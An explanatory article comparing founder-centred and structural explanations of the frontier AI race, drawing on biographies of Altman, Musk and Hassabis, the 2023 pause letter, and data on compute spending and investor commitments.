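# Founder-centred journalism and structural accounts of the AI industry

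## What are founder-centred and structural accounts of the AI industry?

Founder-centred and structural accounts are two ways of explaining why a handful of companies are hurrying to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). A founder-centred account explains a company's conduct mainly by the character, beliefs and relationships of its leaders. A structural account explains it mainly by the company's funding, suppliers, competitors, legal form and regulation. Biographies and magazine profiles are usually founder-centred, while economists and policy analysts usually give structural accounts, often of the same events.

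### The companies and their leaders

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Training and running these models requires chips, data centres and electricity, which the industry collectively calls "compute", and compute is expensive. The Economist's *Elon Musk’s xAI goes after Sam Altman’s OpenAI* gave an estimated cost of $4.5 billion for the machine that xAI switched on in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

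The AI race is competition among companies and states to build more capable AI first, which puts pressure on them to spend less time on safety. That pressure makes the race a public concern, since rivalry alone is ordinary in business. Some people inside the companies share the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff of rival AI companies jointly asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" development, though they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

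Three men dominate the popular story. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and earlier headed Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs startups. Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI with Altman, fell out with him and later started xAI. Demis Hassabis, once a videogame designer, co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he gave up the chief executive's title and became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations. *The Control Key* (Isaacson, 2023) begins the story of Musk's fears about AI in 2012, when he met Hassabis at a conference.

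The companies' ownership and names have changed since then. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The name changed again in October, to SpaceXSI. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, and OpenAI is preparing to do so in 2027, according to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026).

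| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis and two partners found DeepMind in London |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and nine others found OpenAI as a non-profit |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board after his co-founders refuse him control |
| 2019 | OpenAI sets up a profit-making arm; Microsoft makes its first investment |
| 2021 | Researchers who have left OpenAI found Anthropic |
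| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Musk incorporates X.AI; OpenAI releases its model GPT-4; Musk and others call for a pause |
| July 2023 | Musk announces xAI to the public |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| February 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI and Altman |
| October 2025 | OpenAI turns its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose |
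| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| May 2026 | A jury finds that Musk brought his suit too late |
| August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive at Google DeepMind |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public |

### Swapping the person, swapping the position

Both kinds of account rest on a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. A founder-centred account implies that the company would have acted differently under another person, even with the same funding, rivals and legal form. To test a structural account, one can ask whether the same person would have acted differently in another position, for example if Altman had run a state laboratory with a fixed budget and no competitor within five years of it. The two accounts are compatible, since both the person and the position can matter.

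Whether a founder made a difference depends partly on who would have had the job instead. Someone picked at random would presumably run OpenAI very differently from Altman, but boards choose among the few people who want such a job and whom investors trust, and those people may be much alike. The answer also depends on how specifically the outcome is described. Perhaps no particular person was needed for some company to release a popular chatbot in the early 2020s, but several particular people may have been needed for OpenAI to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Writers who describe the outcome more specifically will therefore tend to give individuals more importance, even when they agree with other writers about the facts.

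These tests remain mostly thought experiments. OpenAI's board came closest to running one when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but his return within days cut it short.

Real works mix the two kinds of explanation and differ in emphasis. In May 2025, Keach Hagey published *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, and Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a critique of the economics and politics of the whole industry. Yet Hao corroborates virtually everything that Hagey reports about Altman's dishonesty, according to Transformer's *Book Review*, which recommends Hagey's biography to anyone who wants to understand "the forces behind Altman and OpenAI". The Economist's review, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, adds that some of the traits that nearly wrecked OpenAI also helped it to gather money, data and computing power. This observation is hard to classify as founder-centred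 or structural, because Altman's talent for raising money is part of his character, while the money he raises is part of OpenAI's position.

A story's form doesn't determine which kind of explanation it gives. Researchers who study news distinguish episodic frames, which focus on particular people or events, from thematic frames, which focus on trends, institutions and background conditions. An episodic story can still give a structural explanation, as when a reporter follows one executive through a bad week and concludes that the executive had no real choice.

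### Cause and blame

Someone has causal responsibility for an outcome if they made a difference to it, whether or not they deserve blame. Blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly and should answer for it. In everyday talk "responsible" covers both, and people arguing about AI companies switch between the two meanings, often without saying which they intend.

Suppose two factories on a river each release enough poison on the same night to kill every fish. Neither owner made a difference, in the sense that the fish would have died even if one of them had held back. Yet both did wrong, and hardly anyone would excuse one owner because the other was just as bad. Now suppose there is only one factory, and a worker there kills the fish by emptying a tank of poison that a supplier had wrongly labelled as clean water. The worker deserves no blame, even though the fish would have survived if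 the worker hadn't emptied the tank.

An AI race looks more like the two factories. Even if every plausible chief executive of OpenAI would have hurried, Altman may still have been wrong to hurry. If his character did speed things up, a critic would still have to show that the speed was dangerous, and that he knew this or should have known it, before concluding that he acted wrongly. Competitive pressure may also count as an excuse, since people commonly judge someone more gently for acting under threat of ruin. How much that threat excuses is a moral question, and a finding that the pressure was real does not answer it. A person may also deserve some blame for the pressure itself, because people make structures. Altman, Musk and their co-founders chose OpenAI's first legal form, and its later leaders chose to take Microsoft's money.

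### The founding of xAI, told twice

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause in the training of powerful AI, yet he also set up a company to train it. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It objected both to an "out-of-control race" and to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so it contained elements of both structural and founder-centred accounts.

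Musk founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter, according to a Nevada business filing reported in IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023). Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) also place the registration in March, with Musk as sole director. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, wrongly puts the signing before the incorporation.

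The founder-centred account of this episode begins with a quarrel. Musk helped to found OpenAI, tried to take control of it in early 2018, failed and left. OpenAI then prospered without him. Sherwood News recounts that after investors valued it at $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch", and within months he had a rival company. The Economist calls Musk's creation of xAI "fuelled by grievance", and a Wall Street Journal story about the feud, carried by To Vima, likewise presents xAI as a step in a worsening friendship. On this account, the open letter calling for a pause was a manoeuvre, or at best a gesture. Musk himself said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record, Fortune (2023) reported. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court why he had not disclosed his new company, he replied that the letter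 was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to techyes. This account implies that a man with the same fortune but no grudge against Altman would have stayed out of the AI industry.

An account centred on competition starts with ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million users by early February 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and on 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic introduced its model Claude. Musk's filing of 9 March looks like part of the same rush. By July he was describing xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz (2023) in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*. This account is also consistent with his signature, because a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer to compete if they expect the others to carry on. Musk gave roughly that reason when he launched the company. NBC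 San Diego quoted him as saying that he would "press pause" if he could, but he did not think it realistic, so he had decided to build AI in what he considered a good way.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, defended Musk along the same lines in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted from MIT Technology Review. Tegmark argued that a chief executive who paused alone would lose to competitors and then lose the job to "someone who doesn't want to pause". Tegmark is not neutral, since Musk has funded and advised his institute. The view of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is perhaps more useful, because he had no broken friendship with Altman that could explain his conduct. *Elon Musk, an OpenAI Cofounder, Now Leads Call for an AI Development Pause* reports that Pichai, asked whether he would tell his engineers to stop, saw "no way to do this effectively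 without getting governments involved", though he too had a business reason to say so.

The dates do not fully support either story. They rule out the most flattering version, in which Musk reluctantly built his own company only after his request for a pause was refused. His defenders have to say instead that he foresaw the refusal, but his statements to that effect date from June and July, after the fact. The dates do not quite prove hypocrisy either. The signatories asked for a halt only to training beyond GPT-4, and a six-month pause beginning in March would have ended before xAI released its first model in November 2023. Musk could have signed in good faith and lost very little. OpenAI would have lost much more, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

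Tegmark's argument about competition explains why a sitting chief executive cannot stop, but it does much less to explain why an outsider would start an AI company. Nobody could replace Musk as sole director of X.AI, and no AI company was about to ruin him, since his wealth lay in cars and rockets. A structural account can fill this gap by pointing to how much money and talent was available. Sriram and colleagues list founding staff from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and The Economist reported that xAI was said to be worth $50 billion in less than two years. Yet few people could have drawn on that money and talent as quickly as Musk did, so the explanation still depends partly on him.

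Messages from early 2023 would be better evidence of Musk's motives than further statements from him, which would not settle much. If the messages showed that he was ready to drop xAI if OpenAI and Google agreed to stop, they would favour the explanation based on competition. If they showed that he meant to go ahead regardless, they would favour the explanation based on Musk himself. Comparing him with other billionaires would also help. If several without a grudge had founded frontier AI companies in the same months, his grudge would seem unnecessary to the explanation. If he was the only one to do so among the many who could have paid for it, something about him would need explaining. Some evidence fits either explanation. Years before xAI, Musk told the OpenAI team in an email quoted by Sherwood News that catching up with Google "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". The email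 could be read as a sign that he could not bear to come second, or as an accurate estimate of what competing would cost.

Whether Musk did wrong is a separate question, and part of the answer does not depend on which story is true. Even if he had every right to enter a race he could not stop, he may still have owed it to the other signatories to tell them he had just registered an AI company.

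## What do the books and profiles of Altman, Musk and Hassabis say caused the race?

Four books and one long magazine article contain most of the popular story. The books are Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023), Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which is about Hassabis. The article is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman in the New Yorker (April 2026). All five are founder-centred to some degree, but they explain the race differently. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz point to a trait Altman has shown throughout his career. Isaacson and Mallaby put more weight on the distrust between a few rich and gifted men, and Mallaby adds the scientists' desire to make the discovery. Olson comes closest to a structural account.

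### Altman's character

Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Altman for her biography, portrays him as a man who has hardly changed. Transformer highlights early episodes that resemble OpenAI's later history. At Loopt, Altman's first startup, which let phone users share their location, senior managers complained to the board that he "sometimes said things that weren't true". Later, a dozen of the company's leaders asked for a new chief executive. When people worried about privacy, Altman talked up the danger himself, then presented Loopt as the company that took it seriously. He took the same message to Washington, where he suggested that lawmakers regulate the industry early, with Loopt's help. At Y Combinator, its founder Jessica Livingston was hurt to learn how much time he was spending on OpenAI, and reportedly did not speak to him for years. One partner defended him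 as a moral man who "moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

In this account, someone who can persuade each listener that he shares their goals will raise money and recruit staff faster than a more candid person could. He will also be harder to restrain, because the people who might slow him down learn too late what he has told everyone else.

Farrow and Marantz reached a similar view from a larger body of evidence. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and many times to Altman himself. They also drew on the memos behind his dismissal in 2023 and on private notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. They describe a long run of small deceptions, some of them pointless, but found no single damning document. For example, colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion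 ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke. Farrow sums him up as someone who "very often wants what you want in this moment".

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI to rival Google. He told researchers that OpenAI would be a non-profit willing to slow down for safety. This pitch persuaded Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist and, Marantz says, turned down $6 million a year at Google.

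Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of a meeting between Altman and American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017. Altman told them that China had begun its own Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at any intellectual task, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said "I've heard things". He promised to send one official evidence but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

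OpenAI's executives also discussed what became known inside the company as the "countries plan", under which the United States, China and Russia would bid against one another for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party has reason to compete even though all would do better by holding back. Every government would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous to be the one that didn't. The executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked of quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI calls it one of many ideas it considered for a time.

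OpenAI's charter included a "merge-and-assist" clause, which was meant to restrain the company. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with another responsible laboratory and start helping it if that laboratory came close to AGI first. When OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Amodei put preserving this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

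In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that the team received between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed the company was saving its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

### Distrust of Google, and then of one another

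Isaacson shadowed Musk for two years, sitting in on his meetings and interviewing his family, colleagues and some of his enemies. He traces Musk's part in the race to a conversation with Hassabis and an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a hostile AI could follow the colonists there. Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species when Musk worried about machines replacing people. Musk concluded that he could not trust Page with the technology. He tried to buy DeepMind before Google could, failed, and helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight.

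Mallaby tells the same story from Hassabis's side. He acknowledged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that over nearly four years he spent about thirty-five hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred other people, but not to Altman. He attributes Musk's bid for DeepMind more to ambition than to fear, since Musk "wants to be the dominant industrialist of the twenty-first century". Mallaby says Hassabis refused because Musk had no serious computing power to offer. Musk was receptive when Altman suggested founding a rival laboratory the following year.

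Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work as one team, so that nobody would need to hurry. LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby's account of how that hope ended. In 2015, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, listened to the lab's plans, and "then used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that the founding of OpenAI "represented the Fall" to people who believed in a single project.

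Musk's distrust of Page helped to produce OpenAI. Amodei's distrust of Altman helped to produce Anthropic ("The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", Amodei wrote in his notes), and Musk's quarrel with Altman preceded xAI. If these accounts are right, personal distrust increased the number of competitors, which gave each company more reason to worry about being overtaken. This is the most convincing causal claim in the founder-centred literature, because it links particular relationships to a feature of the industry that an economist would also consider important. But each new company also needed funding, and Mallaby observes that many scientists who left the big laboratories in the last few years have been able to raise money, whether or not they could build a business.

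The books disagree about who started the race, and either account calls for caution. Isaacson, who spent two years beside Musk, presents him as responding to Page. Mallaby spent thirty-five hours with Hassabis and describes him as responding to Musk and Altman. Both may be right that each man believed he was answering someone else's aggression. But a biographer who depends on one participant will probably hear that participant's version of who moved first.

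The timing also complicates the story. Mallaby says that DeepMind was a little perturbed by the loss of Sutskever but otherwise "super chill" about OpenAI until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. So DeepMind began to hurry only when its hostile rival had a successful product, about seven years after that rival was founded. Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war". Knowles (2026) recounts in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a Spectator review of Mallaby's book, that Pichai declared a "code red" and told DeepMind to concentrate on building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Google also merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, though the two teams disliked each other. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

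### The wish to discover

Mallaby's third kind of explanation applies to scientists generally, but his main example is Hassabis. As a teenager, Hassabis turned down a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to study computer science at Cambridge. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis, on stage beside Mallaby, said he was told as a boy to do his best and took this to mean working "to the point of complete exhaustion, just prior to near-death". He told Mallaby that when he sits at his desk at two in the morning, he feels reality "screaming" at him, trying to tell him something.

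Mallaby also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. At a meeting of the Royal Society in London, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The answer recalls J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Mallaby had planned to raise the comparison tactfully but found that he didn't need to, because Altman likes to mention that he shares Oppenheimer's birthday, and Hassabis was pleased that DeepMind's first office stood near the London crossing where Leo Szilard thought of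 the nuclear chain reaction.

Hinton's remark is good evidence that fear of the consequences did not stop at least one eminent researcher, but it has two weaknesses as an explanation of the race. First, if many scientists feel the same pull, replacing Hassabis with another able researcher would not remove it. Second, wanting to make a discovery is different from wanting to release a product before a competitor, and in Hassabis's case the two conflicted. He and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as mere engineering, and according to the LessWrong review, DeepMind fell behind around 2019 because it underestimated how much AI would improve by being made larger. Scientific ambition may explain why DeepMind existed in 2010, when almost nobody would fund it, but for some years it seems to have made the company slower to join the race.

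### Idealists who needed money

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, pairs Altman with Hassabis. In *Supremacy* she describes how both men believed that AGI would benefit humanity and tried to protect it from commercial pressure through unusual legal arrangements. Hassabis and his partners spent years negotiating with Google over a structure that would have let DeepMind govern itself, but they failed to win more independence, as Olson first reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. Altman had OpenAI's non-profit board. In her account, both men compromised because they needed computers that only a few giant companies could supply.

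This account explains the founders' aims by their characters, but the outcome by their dependence on Google and Microsoft. Much of Mallaby's material supports Olson. He devotes a chapter to Hassabis's attempts to leave Google, but rejects the view that DeepMind could have stayed independent, because the research "needed so much capital". Digitopoly's review of the book, written for IEEE Micro, agrees and adds that nobody in London was willing to fund the research, even though the city is a world-class financial centre. The LessWrong review disagrees, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough, though with difficulty. But OpenAI is weaker evidence for independence than it looks, because it raised its money years later, when AI had become more fashionable, and its first large investor was Microsoft, which obtained the power to block mergers.

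### From character to outcome

Hagey's main finding is that Altman hardly changed. If he behaved in the same way at Loopt as at OpenAI, his behaviour cannot by itself explain why the first job ended in a modest sale and the second in a contest among some of the world's largest companies. Something else must have differed, such as the state of the technology or the amount that investors would spend on it. His character could still have been necessary, since a more scrupulous person running OpenAI might have recruited fewer researchers and raised less money. Testing that would require comparing Altman with other people in a similar position, which a biography of one person does not do.

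Mallaby reports one decision that comes close to such a comparison. Within two years of starting work on predicting the shapes of proteins, DeepMind had built the best system in the world. The head of the team thought the full problem was impossible and wanted to declare victory. Hassabis disagreed and put someone else in charge, and by 2020 the new leader had solved the problem. It is fairly clear that the team would have stopped short of this if its first leader had had the final say, and so that Hassabis made a difference. But the same refusal to settle for less had ruined Elixir, the games company he ran before DeepMind, so the trait alone does not explain success. The protein work was also a scientific project, not part of the rush to release chatbots.

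Hassabis's part in the race is weak evidence for the importance of character. Mallaby thinks that his concern for safety is sincere, and Knowles says that he would clearly rather use AI against disease or climate change than to help people write emails. Yet when Pichai told him to compete with ChatGPT, he did, and Mallaby says that Google overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. Hassabis has also been fiercely competitive since he played chess as a child, so a biographer could use his character to explain why he competed. But a biographer could also have cited his conscience if he had refused, so this kind of explanation is flexible enough to fit either choice.

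If Farrow is right that Altman tends to want whatever the person across the table wants, Altman would be unusually sensitive to his position. He would sound frightened when OpenAI needed frightened researchers and cheerful when it needed investors and a friendly White House, which is roughly what happened between his blog posts of 2015 and 2025. Mowshowitz is inclined to think that Altman was candid about the dangers for longer than suited the business, but he allows that Altman may have "followed incentives the whole way", since OpenAI depended on employees who thought it an especially noble place to work. If he did, the more accurate the New Yorker's portrait is, the less Altman's own convictions explain. Many of his critics have an answer, because they also describe a relentless desire for power, which would push him in one direction whatever his audience wanted. The two descriptions imply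 different behaviour if racing became unprofitable, and nobody has yet been able to observe that.

The reporting nevertheless uncovers some causes of the race that no study of balance sheets could have found. The best example is the countries plan. Farrow and Marantz found that OpenAI's executives had considered creating competition in order to raise money, and that the threat of resignations helped to stop them. OpenAI's finances would show only that it needed money and faced competitors. The false rumour about Anthropic suggests that the date of ChatGPT's release depended partly on a mistake about what a rival was doing. Programmers also took large pay cuts to work for a non-profit that promised to be careful, so the founding pitch made it cheaper to start a second leading laboratory.

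Other episodes establish only that a leader was dishonest. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project would show one man stoking a race if the officials had believed him and funded OpenAI, but the company's first billion came from Microsoft two years later. The dispute over the merger clause is more instructive, because the clause was one of the few written commitments that could have taken OpenAI out of the race. On Amodei's account, Altman misled him about what happened to it, but Microsoft gained the veto. The lie caused something important only if the truth would have led Amodei to resign earlier or force a better contract. Microsoft might instead have insisted and got its way. The safety team's missing compute is a similar case. A company under less commercial pressure might have found the promise to provide it easier to keep, and an honest executive under the same pressure might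 not have made the promise.

These doubts concern causal responsibility, and they do much less to weaken the case for blame. If Altman misled colleagues about a safeguard, he wronged them whether or not the safeguard would have survived. Few people would say that Hassabis acted wrongly by founding DeepMind in 2010, but that decision probably did more to bring about the race than any of Altman's small deceptions, because it gave Google a leading laboratory and Musk something to fear. Readers who finish the New Yorker article convinced that Altman cannot be trusted have learned something important about him, but not whether a trustworthy person in his job would have gone more slowly.

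### How reviewers divided

Reviewers of the New Yorker article mostly accepted its facts. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) called it "meticulously researched and sourced" and credited Altman for cooperating. Mowshowitz judged the article mostly fair, but thought that it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school and that some passages were arranged to catch Altman out. He also reports that Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, disputes the article's account of how Altman left Y Combinator, though he thinks Graham's denial doesn't contradict what the reporters wrote.

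Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could help to make a biological weapon, and argues for outside review of his decisions. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it hardly depends on the evidence about Altman's honesty, since one might not want an honest executive to decide such a thing alone either. Farrow, who co-wrote the most damaging portrait of Altman, seems to think that replacing him would not be enough. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he says that he took on the story because of "bigger structural issues", that many of Altman's rivals share a "race-to-the-bottom mentality", and that the companies have "nothing but incentive to go fast".

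The disagreement over Mallaby's book was partly about his closeness to Hassabis. Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain wrote in The Wire that Mallaby's admiration "sometimes tips into advocacy". They thought his portrait of Altman was less nuanced than that of Hassabis, and noted that Mustafa Suleyman, another founder of DeepMind, gives a very different account of his own departure. Knowles admired the life story but was tired of the references to God.

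Several reviewers valued the biographies for what they reveal about the industry. Transformer preferred Hagey's *The Optimist* to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* partly because it is also a short history of twenty years of technology, but complained that Hagey sometimes lets Altman have the last word. The LessWrong review credits Mallaby with explaining "why AI became a race rather than a Manhattan Project", but doubts his apparent view that a race was inevitable. Mallaby, or perhaps Hassabis speaking through him, suggests that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to restrain rivalry within the United States. The review objects that most of the book shows Musk and Altman starting a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. That is a fair objection to the China argument, but the race could still have been inevitable for another reason.

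The Digitopoly review draws both structural and founder-centred lessons from Mallaby's book. It doubts that DeepMind could have survived without a company like Google, and it expresses alarm that the preferences of so few people determine decisions about safety. These points are compatible, because a founder may have had no choice about whose money to take but considerable choice about how to use it. The review also points out that Mallaby does not mention the half a million dollars that America's National Science Foundation gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in 2009, when nobody else would fund her, for work that helped to make modern AI possible. Mohan and Chain similarly complain that the writers and artists whose work trained the systems get only a brief mention, and that the workers who review the models' answers are largely absent.

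## What do accounts centred on capital and computing power say caused the race?

Even the admiring biographies concede that Hassabis and Altman needed other people's money to build their companies. Accounts centred on capital and computing power trace the race to that dependence. They argue that training a leading model takes compute on a scale that few companies can afford, and that the companies paying for it expect returns that make it hard to go slowly. They disagree about who holds the power and whether anyone could have avoided the arrangement, but most would agree that a new chief executive of OpenAI would face the same pressures.

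### From larger models to larger obligations

A model's parameters are the numbers that a company adjusts during training to improve the model's answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training text. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the calculations, and doubling the text as well quadruples them. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, which reduces the calculations needed, but their developers still want more chips for each new version. In July 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described a Beijing company looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips, despite American export restrictions, because it planned a much larger model.

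Companies seldom publish the cost of training a single model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports a broader figure from the prospectus Anthropic issued in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models in the first half of the year, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve existing customers. The $9.7 billion covers research of every kind, so it overstates the cost of any one model.

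Very few companies can pay for this out of their own income. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compiled forecasts of the four biggest spenders' capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and chips.

| Company | 2026 spending, as forecast in January | 2026 spending, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
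| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The spending strains even these companies. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down.

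OpenAI has no older business to pay for its computers, so it has to raise money from investors or persuade suppliers, which are often the same companies, to carry part of the cost. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes the chips inside them, and OpenAI announced agreements with both on the same day. Some of their investment will presumably come back to them as payment.

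Investors expect a return on these sums. The February deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion, not counting the new money. By November the figure was $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about thirty-five times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026, so investors who paid that price are relying on very fast growth.

OpenAI is relying on it too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. It projected that revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that OpenAI would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over the period. In February OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same things.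 Deutscher cites a report that by July OpenAI already had more than $665 billion of contractual commitments for chips and data centres.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how such commitments could hurry a company. Kahn puts the company's future purchases of cloud computing at a minimum of $475 billion, and its total commitments at up to $750 billion once leased chips are included. Anthropic must pay much of this however little its customers use, while many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. The owners of the machines cannot wait for a better moment either, because the machines age. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its recent investment in technical infrastructure, generally last six years.

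Revenue also seems to follow new models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and began to speed up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong new OpenAI model. A company with fixed bills, and customers who move to whichever model is best, has good reason to release its next model soon. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't depend on investors giving orders.

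The totals can still overstate the pressure. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. A company in that position could survive a late release. Its leaders also chose to sign the contracts that now put them under pressure, presumably because they already wanted to grow quickly, so the obligations are partly a result of the race as well as a cause of it.

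A company could face pressure to sell without giving in to pressure to neglect safety. Compute connects the two pressures because a chip running safety experiments cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. When OpenAI's safety researchers received far less compute than the company had promised them, they suspected it was using the compute to serve customers instead.

### Control without ownership

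The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that one company can control another without owning it. She makes this argument in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, written for the British think tank Common Wealth with data up to early 2024. One of her examples is a hotel franchise, where the owner of the brand sets the rules and prices and takes a share of the revenue, while someone else owns the hotel. Rikap calls this "control beyond ownership" and thinks that the largest technology companies have a similar hold over the AI start-ups they supply.

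Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 65% of the world market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers instead of buying them. Start-ups that cannot afford a data centre have to rent, and Rikap calls them "endless rent payers". The same three companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. Investing gives them early knowledge of a start-up's work and a chance to steer its research, and they recover some of the money when the start-up rents their machines. They also employ many leading academics part-time and sit on the committees that choose papers for the main conferences, so they help decide what other researchers regard as the frontier.

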